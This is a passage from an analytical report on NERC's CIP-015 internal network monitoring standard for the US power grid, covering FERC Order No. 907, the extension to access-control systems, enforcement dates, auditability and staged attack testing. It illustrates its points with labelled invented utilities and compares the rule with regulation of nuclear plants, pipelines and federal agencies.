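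They wanted FERC to let utilities install monitoring inside the perimeter first. NERC could then study whether attackers were targeting the systems outside it. If FERC insisted on extending the standard to those systems, they asked it to let the drafters choose the riskiest ones and to give NERC until a year after CIP-015-1 took effect to submit the new text. Under the current schedule, that deadline would have been October 2029.

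#### FERC's answer

On 26 June 2025, FERC rejected most of this in Order No. 907. FERC argued that the most critical environment does not end at the perimeter, because someone who controls a login server can enter the perimeter as a trusted user. A VPN system can also count as an EACMS, and CISA had warned in 2024 that attackers were exploiting flaws in certain VPN products. FERC considered the threat well established and saw no need for another study.

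FERC's reasoning about the path of an attack is convincing, given the VPN break-ins in Ukraine and Poland. A utility that monitors only inside the perimeter may not see an intruder collecting passwords and creating accounts outside it.

Some of FERC's other evidence is weaker. It cited a NIST estimate that more than 75% of network traffic is now east-west, but the estimate comes from a guide to company networks in general. It does not show how much traffic passes between a utility's login and badge servers, or how much of that traffic would help reveal an attack.

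FERC criticised the associations for offering no evidence that the extension would be inefficient. It said it believed the benefits would outweigh the costs, but it did not estimate either.

The associations had a good point about overlapping sensors. In the invented attack on Larkfield, the control centre's sensor recorded the intruder's connection from the login server to the engineering laptop at 02:14. But it did not record the login at 02:10, and it would not have detected an intruder who spent a month on the login server before going further. Larkfield could cover that server with its existing office tools, so the extension would not necessarily require it to buy everything twice.

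FERC did not let the drafters exempt systems that only monitor access, but it left NERC free to propose an equally effective alternative. It gave NERC twelve months from 2 September 2025, when the order took effect, to submit a wider standard.

### Where Larkfield's "inside" ends

Order No. 907 finally defined the CIP-networked environment. It consists of the systems inside the perimeter and the network segments outside it that connect to EACMS and PACS, run between them or lie within them. FERC's wording is slightly confusing because it says the environment includes "one or more" of these kinds of segment, but in reply to NERC's questions, FERC confirmed that the environment includes traffic within and between EACMS and PACS. It also includes messages between a PACS and its controllers, and traffic to and from systems that only monitor access.

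The definition applies to Larkfield as follows:

| Traffic | Inside the CIP-networked environment? |
|---|---|
| Workstation to control server | Yes, because both are inside the perimeter |
| Login server to engineering laptop | Yes, because the segment connects to an EACMS |
| Login server to badge server | Yes, because it runs between an EACMS and a PACS |
| Badge server to the controllers for the doors | Yes, because FERC specifically included such messages |
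| Billing computer to office email server | No, because neither machine controls or monitors access to the protected systems |

FERC stressed that the environment does not cover a utility's whole network. OpenPolicy wanted it to include office systems and other internet-connected devices, but FERC said these were outside the scope of the proceeding. An intruder could therefore spend months in Larkfield's office network without CIP-015 requiring anyone to look for them. The requirement applies only once they reach a segment that serves the login or badge server.

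An intruder could use an office computer to connect to the badge server and give an accomplice's card access to the control centre. The accomplice could then walk in and plug a laptop into the control network. Monitoring around the badge server might reveal the connection from an unfamiliar computer, whereas a sensor inside the perimeter would detect nothing until the accomplice arrived.

The definition depends on what a machine does, so Larkfield also needs accurate records of what each machine does. If an office server also checked the passwords of people connecting to the control network, it could count as an EACMS. Larkfield's office technicians might be the only people who knew the server did this. Dragos advises utilities to involve their office IT staff early because they often control these systems.

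### CIP-015-2 and the enforcement dates

NERC started the follow-up project on the day FERC issued Order No. 907. It posted a draft in December 2025 and held the final ballot from 24 February to 5 March 2026. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) for CIP-015-2, the new version won 87.33% approval with a turnout of 91.94%. Its approval was about eleven percentage points higher than that of CIP-015-1, although the new version covered more systems. By then, FERC had decided the main question of scope.

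The board adopted CIP-015-2 on 17 June, and NERC filed it on 1 July, two months before the deadline. FERC approved it 40 days later, on 10 August 2026, by letter order, a short form of decision. Approval of CIP-015-1 had taken a year and involved a proposed rule and a round of comments.

CIP-015-2 adds the EACMS and PACS that FERC wanted. The industry's drafters also added something FERC had not asked for, *shared cyber infrastructure*, such as a physical computer that runs several virtual machines or storage that those machines share. If Larkfield ran its control server and data archive as virtual machines on one computer, an intruder who controlled that computer could interfere with both.

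Utilities will have to comply in stages. Dragos gives the following schedule:

| Date | Standard in force | What utilities must start monitoring | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | CIP-015-1 | Networks inside the perimeters of control centres and backup control centres | The control centre's internal network |
| 1 October 2029 | CIP-015-2, which replaces CIP-015-1 | EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure for those centres | The login and badge servers |
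| 1 October 2030 | CIP-015-2 | Other medium impact systems with external routable connectivity, the other machines inside their perimeters, and supporting shared infrastructure | The north substation's internal network |
| 1 October 2031 | CIP-015-2 | EACMS, PACS and supporting shared infrastructure for those other medium impact systems | The north substation's firewall and any access servers of its own |

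The dates for networks inside the perimeter agree with NERC's earlier plan. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) for CIP-015-1 starts enforcement at the beginning of the first calendar quarter after a 36-month waiting period. FERC's approval took effect on 2 September 2025, so the waiting period ends on 2 September 2028 and enforcement starts on 1 October 2028. Texas RE gives the same date for control centres and puts the remaining medium impact systems at month 60, which is October 2030. CIP-015-2 therefore did not postpone monitoring inside substations.

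NERC put control centres first because a compromise there poses a greater risk to the grid. In its 2023 plan, it justified the long waiting period by citing the small number of vendors and the time utilities would need to choose data sources and to test and adjust equipment.

The final order of work differs from what the trade associations wanted. Larkfield must monitor the login and badge servers outside its control centre's perimeter a year before it must monitor the inside of the north substation. This order makes sense if one login server gives access to many sites, since monitoring it may protect all of them. But until October 2030, an intruder who gets into the north substation by another route could move between its machines, and Larkfield would not be required to monitor that traffic.

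## What makes a duty to detect intruders auditable

An *auditable requirement* is a duty worded so that an outside auditor can decide from evidence whether a company met it. Ideally, two auditors who look at the same records reach the same answer. The 2009 rule on removing a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours is easy to audit because one record shows when the employee left and another shows when the account closed. The first perimeter standard's call for "strong" identity checks is harder to audit because two auditors could disagree about what counts as strong.

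Detection is harder to audit than most duties because a failure may leave no record. If Larkfield has confirmed no intrusions in three years, its paperwork would look the same whether nobody broke in or its sensors missed everyone who did.

### A process can exist without being followed, and be followed without working

Suppose Larkfield writes a procedure that requires an analyst to look at every alarm within 30 minutes. An auditor could check any of the following:

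- **Whether the process exists.** The auditor reads the procedure and sees who approved it and when.
- **Whether people followed it.** The auditor picks 40 alarms at random and compares the time of each with the time an analyst opened it. If analysts had ignored one alarm in ten, the sample would include at least one ignored alarm about 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁰).
- **Whether it works.** The auditor needs to know if a real intruder would set off an alarm and if the analyst would recognise it. Records of ordinary alarms say little about this, so the auditor needs a real intrusion to examine, or a staged one.

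NERC's audits are set up for the first two checks. According to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026), auditors first ask for a utility's programs, procedures and lists of equipment and staff. They then sample from the lists and ask for detailed evidence on the sampled items. Under the heading "Quality of Evidence", the guide lists letterhead, structure, approvals and change history, all of which concern a document's form.

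Many requirements in the first CIP standards were broad instructions, and compliance was measured mostly by documents. Some required a utility to write a plan without explicitly requiring it to carry the plan out, and in 2008 FERC told NERC to add that duty. Two regional bodies, SPP and ReliabilityFirst, agreed that paperwork was no substitute for compliance but feared that auditors would judge the substance inconsistently. ReliabilityFirst argued that an audit that could lead to a fine must rely only on clearly defined, objective measures. FERC answered that checking only whether a document exists would make audits easier but was too "cursory" to protect the grid.

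ReliabilityFirst makes a good argument about fairness, since a company that faces a fine should know in advance what counts as a violation. But the facts an auditor can check most objectively are the least useful for judging whether anyone would catch an intruder.

### Prescriptive and objective-based rules

A *prescriptive* rule specifies what a company must do, such as review its logs every 90 days. An *objective-based* rule specifies the result the company must achieve and lets it choose the method.

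NERC and many utilities argued in 2008 that the standards should state only the outcome and leave methods to separate guidance. They said that a method written into a standard would exclude better ones and be hard to update, and that if every utility adopted nearly the same solution, one flaw could expose them all. PSEG, a utility group, added that attackers would know which technology to target. FERC thought that some rules had to specify the method to be enforceable, and that utilities needed more certainty about what would satisfy them. It mostly settled for asking NERC for more guidance, which could be in the form of examples.

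NERC's drafters described CIP-015 as an "objective-based standard". NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2024) says it would be "untenable" to draft detailed data collection rules for every existing network and technology. The drafters also chose not to define "anomalous". NERC explained that they found the Merriam-Webster definition good enough.

An objective-based rule can be flexible, but it needs an objective that someone can measure. It might require a utility to detect a test intruder within four hours in at least eight of ten attempts. CIP-015-1 sets no such target. The drafters removed the words "increased the probability of" from the first draft of R1. They also replaced "appropriate action" with "further action(s)", which leaves an auditor less room to object that a utility responded badly to an alarm.

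Under the measures in NERC's final text, a utility must provide its documented processes and evidence that it implemented them. Examples of evidence for R1 include a written rationale for the choice of data sources, the monitoring system's settings, and records of what the utility detected and how it responded. Failing to implement one of the three parts of R1 is a "high" severity violation, and implementing none of them is "severe". No severity level depends on whether the utility ever detected an intruder. In the December 2025 draft of the wider standard, quoted in NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025), the example evidence for choosing data sources is still a documented rationale.

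CIP-015 is therefore objective-based in that it lets utilities choose how to meet its objective, but the evidence it calls for mostly documents their processes. The records of past detections and responses are the most useful evidence, because they at least show what staff did.

#### What auditors will look for

NERC publishes worksheets on how auditors should assess compliance with each standard. Under a draft of the *Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* (2017) for the perimeter standard, they should verify that a utility has a documented process requiring every applicable device on a routable network to be inside a defined perimeter. An auditor can then compare a list of devices with a network diagram, but there is no similar list of anomalies that the utility should have found.

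ReliabilityFirst's August *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) announced new worksheets for the eleven revised CIP standards but did not mention one for CIP-015-1, which was still more than two years from enforcement. For now, utilities have to rely on informal advice. Georgoulis, an analyst at Texas RE, suggests that they consider where and how they collect data and how they define "anomalous".

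Nozomi Networks' *NERC CIP-015 in Practice #8* makes the most specific predictions, drawing on two consultants, one who was briefly a regional CIP auditor and another who spent five years at FERC. They expect auditors to be most interested in why a utility chose its monitoring points, since everything else depends on that choice. They also advise each utility to write down its own definition of an anomaly, because otherwise the auditor will supply one. This advice is sensible, but it means that a utility partly sets the standard it will be audited against.

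### "Mutual distrust" in 2008

An earlier attempt by FERC to put a security principle into the standards shows how auditability can shape a rule. In 2007, FERC proposed that NERC amend CIP-003-1, the standard on security management, to give direction on *mutual distrust*. Under this principle, each utility would protect itself from whatever was outside its own control system, because control networks were connected and an intruder in one could reach the next. FERC's examples of such protection included firewalls, software that checks incoming data, and procedures for manually setting up connections for vendor maintenance.

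The comments on this proposal were mixed:

- **FirstEnergy**, a utility, agreed with the aim but wanted flexibility, because each company's network might need its own kind of protection. It also warned that a common method could let one successful attack work everywhere.
- **ISO-NE** thought mutual distrust was a useful idea when designing a secure system, but objected to using it as a measurable requirement. It asked FERC to drop the matter.
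- **Northern Indiana**, another utility, said that if the principle applied without qualification, it would have to cut its link to the Midwest ISO, which coordinated its part of the grid. It trusted the Midwest ISO and wanted an exemption for such coordinators.
- **Entergy** wanted a definition of "mutual distrust" to avoid ambiguity in enforcement. It also pointed out that NIST had already published good material on the subject.
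- **MidAmerican** wanted clarification of both "mutual distrust" and "outside world". It worried that extra layers of security would delay messages in systems tuned to particular communication rates.

FERC told Northern Indiana that mutual distrust meant "the exercise of appropriate skepticism when communicating", not a refusal to communicate. It also rejected ISO-NE's view that guidance was unnecessary, arguing that utilities could not fully understand their duties without some idea of how distrust applies in modern security. But it saw no need for a formal definition. FERC had first proposed changing the mandatory standard, but in the end it only ordered NERC to provide guidance. It let NERC decide whether to put any of that guidance in the standard or leave it all in separate documents, so utilities might be free to ignore it.

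ISO-NE was right that an auditor could not measure "appropriate skepticism", but some of the practices that follow from it would have been easy to audit. A rule could have required a utility to keep vendor connections closed until an employee opened one, and to record the name and time on each occasion. FERC's own example of connections set up by hand was close to this. FERC could still have asked for specific duties based on the general principle.

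Even a strict version of mutual distrust would not have required utilities to assume a breach. FERC described the principle as not trusting any communication "crossing an electronic security perimeter", wherever it came from. Larkfield would have had to distrust messages from a neighbouring utility, but its control server could still have trusted every request from the workstations inside the perimeter, even if an intruder was using one of them.

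### The fear of being penalised for a stricter policy

The 2008 order dealt with another problem with any rule based on a company's own procedures. CIP-003-1 required each utility to write and implement a security policy, and FERC wanted NERC to suggest further topics for these policies. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, and Ontario Power feared that a utility whose policy went beyond the standards could be penalised for missing its own stricter target. Entergy added that having to document every exception might lead companies to write less rigorous policies. Xcel said utilities would similarly put fewer details in their plans if each detail became enforceable.

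FERC replied that a utility should not face a penalty for departing from a policy if it recorded its reasons and broke no other requirement. It made a similar allowance for plans, but treated "merely ignoring" a plan as the same as not having one. It also wanted auditors to look at exceptions, because enough of them would leave little of the policy in effect.

This was a reasonable compromise, though it depends on how auditors apply it, and CIP-015 adds to the old fear. R1 requires a utility to implement its own documented process but sets no time limits. If Larkfield promises to look at alarms within 30 minutes and takes two hours during a storm, an auditor can measure the lapse against Larkfield's own promise. A cautious compliance manager might therefore change "within 30 minutes" to "promptly". That would make Larkfield safer in an audit but give its night shift a vaguer instruction.

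### Three invented utilities

Suppose auditors visit three more invented utilities in 2030. Each has a high impact control centre much like Larkfield's.

| Utility | Process exists? | People follow it? | Monitoring works? | Likely result under CIP-015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbrook, where nobody watches the sensors | Yes | No | No | Violation, if the auditor samples alarms |
| Tarn Valley, with poor paperwork and a skilled team | Hardly any of it in writing | No written process to compare with | Apparently well | Violation |
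| Easton, with good records and a missed staged attack | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably passes |

#### Millbrook

Millbrook bought good sensors, explained in writing where it put them, and wrote a procedure for evaluating alarms, but it assigned nobody to carry out the procedure. It probably complies with the first two parts of R1, since it collects traffic and its software detects anomalies. It violates the third part because no one evaluates those anomalies.

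An auditor who read only the procedure would miss this. But the consultants quoted by Nozomi Networks expect auditors to ask for a sample of alarms from, say, the last three years and check what the utility did about each one, and Millbrook would have nothing to show them.

The result is less certain if a Millbrook employee opens the system once a quarter and marks every alarm "reviewed, harmless". Each alarm now has a record. The consultants think an auditor would certainly raise an anomaly that took three months to close, but they are unsure the auditor could enforce anything. They also doubt that a finding about poor evaluation would be upheld, because the requirement is so vague.

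The auditor might not be able to check whether a utility was right to call an alarm harmless. Utilities must keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years, but R2 lets them delete the traffic data behind an alarm once they have finished acting on it, so the record of the decision may last much longer than the data needed to check it.

#### Tarn Valley

Tarn Valley has three engineers who know its network by heart. Last year they noticed a contractor's infected laptop within ten minutes and disconnected it. But they have written down almost nothing about how they work. Tarn Valley therefore violates R1, which requires documented processes. The lack of a rationale for its data sources could be a high severity violation by itself.

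Xcel suggested in 2008 that, in roughly this situation, a utility should not be fined if it met the substance of a requirement and broke only the documentation provisions. FERC would not promise that. It said that failing a measure almost always means violating the requirement too, and that missing records may deserve a penalty if they prevent auditors from judging compliance.

The auditor has only the engineers' word that ten minutes is typical, and if two of them left, Tarn Valley could lose most of its defence. Finding a violation still seems harsh on the utility that an intruder would probably find hardest to attack, but a few weeks of writing would probably fix it, and NERC has to take such efforts into account when it sets a penalty.

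#### Easton

Easton has complete records, and its analysts open most alarms within 20 minutes. But testers it hired spent two weeks moving from an operator's workstation to the control server without anyone noticing. Easton would probably still pass an audit, because R1 requires methods for detecting anomalous activity but sets no minimum success rate.

One missed attack cannot establish that a method detects nothing, so an auditor could not use it alone to argue that Easton has no method at all. Suppose good monitoring catches 80% of staged attacks and poor monitoring catches 20%. An auditor who initially thought each equally likely at Easton should, after one miss, put the chance of poor monitoring at 80% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2)). That is a strong reason to look further, but fining utilities for every miss would also penalize those with good monitoring after one test in five.

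Easton's test was voluntary, and showing the report to auditors could only prompt awkward questions. The consultants advise utilities to gather more evidence than they expect to need but give auditors only enough to demonstrate compliance. This advice makes sense for Easton, but if every utility followed it, auditors would rarely see the best available evidence about whether monitoring works.

### Testing by staged attack

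Financial regulators in Europe have made staged attacks part of their supervision. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014. One company studies who might attack a particular bank and how, and a team of testers then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. A small group inside the bank knows about the test, but the people who defend the network do not. CBEST has no pass mark. The bank and its regulators discuss the weaknesses the testers found, and the bank agrees to a plan for fixing them.

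The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial companies that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks. Afterwards the testers and the defenders review it together, so the defenders learn what they missed.

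If testers under TIBER-EU and DORA cannot get past an obstacle, the group that knows about the test may also give them a "leg-up", which is access or information that lets them continue from the other side. This is very close to assuming a breach, so even a bank with excellent perimeter defenses learns what would happen if someone got through them.

Under DORA, the authority certifies at the end of a test that the company carried it out according to the rules, not that the defenders did well, so detection itself is not directly audited. The auditable duties are to hold the test, report the findings and produce a plan for dealing with them. This is probably the right choice, because a company that risked a fine for every missed attack would look for the gentlest testers. The authorities' involvement in setting the scope makes an easy test harder to arrange.

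#### What it would cost the grid

Large banks can afford this more easily than many utilities can. CIP-015-1 affects roughly 400 US entities, and testing each one every three years would mean about 133 tests a year. If a team could prepare, carry out and report on two tests a year, the industry would need about 67 teams that understood control systems. A regulator could reduce the burden by limiting tests to the largest control centres, as DORA limits them to selected companies.

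The danger to live equipment is a more serious objection. NIST's guide to industrial control security describes how testers hired to examine a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to its control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. A mistake in a bank's systems can also do a lot of harm, but a grid operator cannot undo a blackout the way a bank can often reverse a wrong payment.

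Testing on a copy of the real machines avoids these dangers, and FERC accepted that compromise for access points in 2008. But Puget Sound, a utility, pointed out in the same proceeding that a copy cannot reproduce all the interactions between those machines. A copy used for an attack test would lack, for example, the staff's ordinary traffic, which intruders try to blend in with.

Some tests would carry much less risk. Testers could attack Larkfield's office network and login server, and stop once they had shown that they could enter the control network. Larkfield could also play recorded attack traffic directly into its monitoring system. The traffic would not reach the control server, and the test would show whether the software raised an alarm and whether anyone responded, but not whether Larkfield had put its sensors in the right places.

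For that, Larkfield could work through real attacks on paper. Spangenberg, who works for the regional body MRO, uses the 2016 attack in Ukraine as an example in *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*. The paper suggests checking that the data sources would reveal a machine sending commands to field equipment when it shouldn't. CIP-015 does not require any of these exercises. A rule that did could require a record of the date, scenario, result and repairs, which an auditor could check without judging how good a utility's monitoring is.

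## Why the requirement took so long

FERC approved the first CIP standards on 18 January 2008. The first duty to monitor traffic inside a perimeter becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028, 20 years and 8 months later. FERC did not propose such a duty until 20 January 2022. The way FERC and NERC make rules might explain the 6 years and 8 months after the proposal, but it can't explain the 14 years before it, when there was no proposal to consider.

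### Where the last 80 months go

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC considers its own proposal | 20 January 2022 to 19 January 2023 | 12 | 15% |
| NERC drafts the standard, holds ballots and files it | 19 January 2023 to 24 June 2024 | 17 | 21% |
| FERC reviews the standard | 24 June 2024 to 26 June 2025 | 12 | 15% |
| Utilities prepare to comply | 26 June 2025 to 1 October 2028 | 39 | 49% |

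Almost half of this time is for utilities to prepare. For Larkfield's north substation, which has the later 2030 deadline, preparation takes up 63 of the 104 months between the proposal and the deadline.

FERC's two stages together took 24 months, seven more than NERC needed to write the standard and get it through the industry vote. Some of that time was unavoidable because FERC has to invite comments and answer them.

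The 2028 date is when a utility can first be in violation. Nothing stops a utility from monitoring earlier, and some already do.

### The industry drafts and votes

One explanation is the division of powers. FERC can order a standard but cannot write it, and the companies that will pay for the standard help draft it and vote on it. On this account, expensive rules arrive late because these companies have a reason to delay them. NERC also has a lot of other work. It had 82 outstanding FERC directives in November 2024, according to NERC's *Informational Filing of Reliability Standards Development Plan 2025–2027* (2024).

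The 82 directives are weak evidence. None concerns cybersecurity. In NERC's breakdown, 52 concern models and studies of equipment such as solar plants and batteries, and 30 concern extreme weather. NERC had also filed CIP-015-1 five months before it made this count. The total also depends on how directives are counted. Four months later, NERC's *Standards Report, Status and Timetable for Addressing Regulatory Directives* (2025) listed only 13 outstanding directives, largely because it groups related instructions.

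One of those 13 comes from the 2008 order that approved the first CIP standards. FERC told NERC to consider whether to register companies that bundle customers' reductions in electricity use, but set no deadline, and 17 years later NERC was still studying the question.

Deadlines seem to matter a great deal. NERC gives high priority to projects with a filing deadline from FERC, and in 2024 it stopped medium and low priority projects from publishing drafts for months at a time. The internal monitoring project had a deadline and took 17 months. The project to adapt the CIP standards to virtualization began in 2016, and NERC did not file the revised standards until July 2024, even though FERC had been concerned enough to order quarterly progress reports in 2020. That project was a bigger job, however, with eleven standards to revise.

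The vote itself added little delay. CIP-015-1 failed its first ballot in March 2024 and passed about six weeks later. Most standards do worse in balloting. In November 2024, NERC reported that its active projects had failure rates of 86% on first ballots, 68% on second and 56% on third.

The work also takes too few hours to explain 17 months. For a project on cloud services, NERC expected to need 13 experts for about 240 hours each. The total of 3,120 hours is roughly a year and a half of work for one person. Most of the delay in such a project comes from waiting for comments, answering them and finding dates when 13 people with other jobs can meet.

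NERC has had trouble shortening this process. *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) reports that new rules allowing shorter comment periods had saved 45 days across all projects. The industry committee that oversees drafting had also become more cautious. Informal comment periods do not require a written answer to every comment, but when one was recommended for a new project, the committee chose a formal period 83% of the time, up from 19% before the reform. NERC's board also gained the power to order an urgent standard itself, but had not used it by May 2025.

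The same process can work much faster. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. On 7 March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security. NERC filed one in 77 days, after an industry vote, and it became enforceable in October 2015.

The division of powers also cannot explain the delay before 2022. FERC could have ordered a monitoring standard at any time, and anyone with a stake in the grid can ask NERC to start developing one. When FERC finally asked, nobody opposed monitoring outright for high impact systems, though FERC might have held back earlier because it expected resistance.

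### Whether auditors could check it

Another possible explanation is that regulators wrote rules about borders first and put off rules about detection because borders are easier to audit.

The 2008 dispute over "mutual distrust", in which ISO-NE objected to turning a design principle into a measurable requirement, gives some support for this. In 2023, FERC also cited the difficulty of auditing as a reason to leave out low impact systems.

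But FERC had asked in 2022 whether utilities would have trouble documenting compliance. The objections it recorded for high and medium impact systems were about money, staff, equipment and outside connections, and hardly any were about audits. If auditability had been the main obstacle for 14 years, the companies facing the audits would probably have raised it then.

CIP-015-1 also avoids the problem by requiring utilities to document a process and show evidence that they follow it. The first CIP standards already contained many duties of that kind, so FERC and NERC could have written a similar monitoring rule in 2008. A rule that tested whether the monitoring worked would have been much harder to write, and they still have not written one. Auditability therefore better explains why the requirement focuses on a documented process than why it took so long.

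### Rules written for listed devices

Most requirements in the CIP standards apply to particular devices. Larkfield can list its control server and workstations, and an auditor can check each one for antivirus software. A message from a workstation to the server is not a device, so on this explanation a requirement to monitor it did not fit easily into the rules.

The drafting history gives this some weight, since NERC's drafters could not fit internal monitoring into CIP-007 and had to write a new standard.

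That was inconvenient, but it took them only months. Since 2008, the rules had also been able to refer to a whole network by its perimeter. CIP-015-1 applies to the networks that a perimeter protects, and every utility with a perimeter already had to know where it was. Version 5 of the standards even required utilities to monitor traffic, though only at the access points. So the focus on devices explains little of the delay for high and medium impact systems, but it helps explain why low impact systems, which utilities do not have to list, are still exempt.

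### Cost, staff and tools

The most common objection in 2022 was that suitable equipment and qualified staff were scarce, so an early deadline would be expensive or impossible to meet.

A group of utilities in the Midwest, the MRO NSRF, told FERC that full implementation for high and medium impact systems would take at least three to five years. It warned that if every utility bought equipment at once, supplies would run short and prices would rise. The Bonneville Power Administration gave a similar estimate. Trade associations said that large companies would also need new or upgraded network equipment and a way to combine data from many sites.

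The objection about staff is easy to underestimate because a utility buys a sensor once but has to keep paying someone to watch the alarms. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours after holidays and training, so keeping one seat occupied at all times takes about five people. CIP-015-1 does not require round-the-clock staffing, but attacks can happen at night, as at Larkfield, where the intruder opened a breaker at 03:20.

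The debate lacked an estimate of what monitoring would cost. FERC noted that the MRO NSRF had given no specific cost estimates, but FERC's own 2023 order did not estimate the cost either. The California Department of Water Resources, which also buys and moves a lot of electricity, asked FERC to consider whether the rule would be cost-effective, but nobody could tell without figures.

The argument about tools was stronger in 2008 than in 2022. Intrusion detection software was common in offices by 2008, and Digital Bond, a small consultancy, had published detection signatures for two industrial protocols. But a utility would have had to assemble and tune much of the system itself. Companies such as Nozomi Networks, founded in 2013, and Dragos, founded in 2016, later made industrial monitoring a product that utilities could buy.

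By 2022, cost and staffing were arguments for a narrower rule and more time to prepare. FERC narrowed the rule and left the timetable to NERC. Microsoft had suggested allowing at least two years to comply, and NERC chose three. With two years, enforcement would have started in October 2027, so the longer period accounts for only one of the 20 years.

### Few publicly known attacks

Regulators and companies tend to act after visible harm. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a major blackout in the United States, so internal monitoring may have looked less urgent than other work.

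The timing is fairly consistent with the idea that incidents prompt new rules. FERC proposed requiring internal monitoring 13 months after the SolarWinds intrusions became public, and cited the intrusions as an example. The Metcalf shooting led to a physical security standard within 30 months.

The Ukrainian blackouts fit less well. In July 2016, seven months after the first of them, FERC responded by opening an inquiry into whether control centres should be separated from the internet and allow only approved programs to run. On the same day, it ordered a standard on the security of suppliers. Neither action would have required utilities to monitor internal traffic. FERC looked first at keeping intruders out and stopping their software.

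A low number of known attacks is also poor evidence that attacks are rare. Utilities reported no cybersecurity incidents to NERC for 2015 or 2016, but a US government response team counted 59 in the wider energy sector in 2016. FERC concluded in 2018 that the reporting threshold was too high, because utilities had to report an incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a reliability task. They might not have had to report an intruder who was collecting passwords without disrupting anything.

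A utility that does not monitor its internal network is less likely to find an intruder there. The lack of known intrusions, which was partly a result of the lack of monitoring, then became a reason not to require monitoring.

### The perimeter as the right first step

The requirement may have come at the right time. A utility with an open network gains more from a firewall than from a sensor that only records intrusions. It also needs to know what equipment it has before it can recognise unusual traffic. With limited money, a sensible regulator would require perimeter security first and internal monitoring later.

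This is a good argument for the order of the work, and the perimeter took a long time to finish. FERC asked for a second defensive measure in 2008, but control centres did not have to monitor traffic at their access points until Version 5 took effect in July 2016.

It explains the length of the wait less well. After July 2016, control centres had their perimeters, their lists of equipment and monitoring at the border. FERC still took five and a half years to propose the next step, although both attacks in Ukraine had happened by the end of 2016. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that FERC asked in a 2020 inquiry whether the standards adequately addressed the "detection of anomalies and events". FERC was therefore considering the gap before SolarWinds became public, but only shortly before.

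### What other regulators required

If the obstacles were general, such as immature tools or the difficulty of auditing detection, other regulators should have faced them too. Four sets of US rules allow a rough comparison.

| Rules for | Written by | What they required inside the network | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The ability to detect attacks on important systems | March 2009 to about the end of 2017 |
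| Major pipelines | Transportation Security Administration | Continuous collection and analysis of data for signs of intrusion | From July 2022, on dates set in each company's plan |
| Federal agencies | White House budget office | Detailed logs, including captured network traffic | August 2021 to August 2023 |
| The power grid | NERC, on FERC's order | Monitoring of traffic inside the perimeter | January 2023 to October 2028 for control centres |

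#### Nuclear plants

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its cybersecurity rule in 2009, it required plants to be able to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. Its guidance from 2010 described monitoring tools they could use. So a US regulator was able to impose a detection requirement just a year after FERC approved the first CIP standards.

The commission had an easier job, however. It approved a security plan for each plant and made it a condition of the plant's licence. That is manageable with about 65 sites, but NERC and its regional bodies oversee more than 1,600 companies.

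Nuclear plants also secured their perimeters first. By the end of 2012, they had to isolate their most important systems, typically with devices that let data out but not in. Most had until about 2017 to finish the rest of the programme. This sequence supports the view that perimeters should come first. The grid's timetable also looks less unusual by comparison, since the nuclear industry took almost nine years to go from rule to full implementation.

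#### Pipelines

In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the US East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue emergency security directives without first inviting public comment. It issued one that month on reporting incidents, and another in July with detailed technical measures.

Pipeline companies complained that the July directive was too rigid for their equipment. A year later, 14 months after the attack, TSA replaced it with a version that set goals and let each company propose its own methods. The new version required continuous monitoring and detection. Some of its requirements still concerned the border, such as investigating when communications between control systems and outside systems differed from a baseline. But companies also had to collect and analyse data to detect unusual behaviour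 on the critical systems themselves.

TSA was much faster than FERC and NERC, but it had to rewrite its first attempt. Its speed could have come from its power to write its own rules or from the shock of the attack, and the comparison doesn't show which, because both were present. The physical security standard that followed the Metcalf attack went through NERC's ballot and still moved quickly, which is some evidence that a visible attack matters more than who writes the rules. But that standard covered relatively few sites, and it first required mostly assessments and plans, which take less time than installing sensors.

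#### Federal agencies

The January 2022 memorandum on zero trust set goals for agencies to meet by the end of September 2024. Agencies were to encrypt traffic inside their networks, which makes the contents harder to inspect, and to use software on each computer to detect attacks. Monitoring network traffic was not the memorandum's main purpose.

An earlier memorandum, from August 2021, was closer to CIP-015. It required agencies to keep specified logs for set periods, including 72 hours of full packet capture, and gave them two years to reach the highest logging level. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed that deadline. A short deadline may therefore not produce monitoring any sooner than a long one.

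Federal agencies had a general duty to monitor their systems long before this requirement. By 2006, NIST's catalogue of security controls called for tools to detect attacks and unauthorised use, and it applied to government-owned power companies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. FERC thus had suitable wording available when it approved the first CIP standards. Some commenters urged it to base the standards on the catalogue, but in 2008 it chose only to have NERC study it. The duty did not guarantee good monitoring, however, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2008 that intrusion detection at the Tennessee Valley Authority had significant limitations.

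### Utilities that did not wait

Voluntary adoption is a useful test of the argument about cost and tools. If monitoring had been impractical, few utilities would have chosen it.

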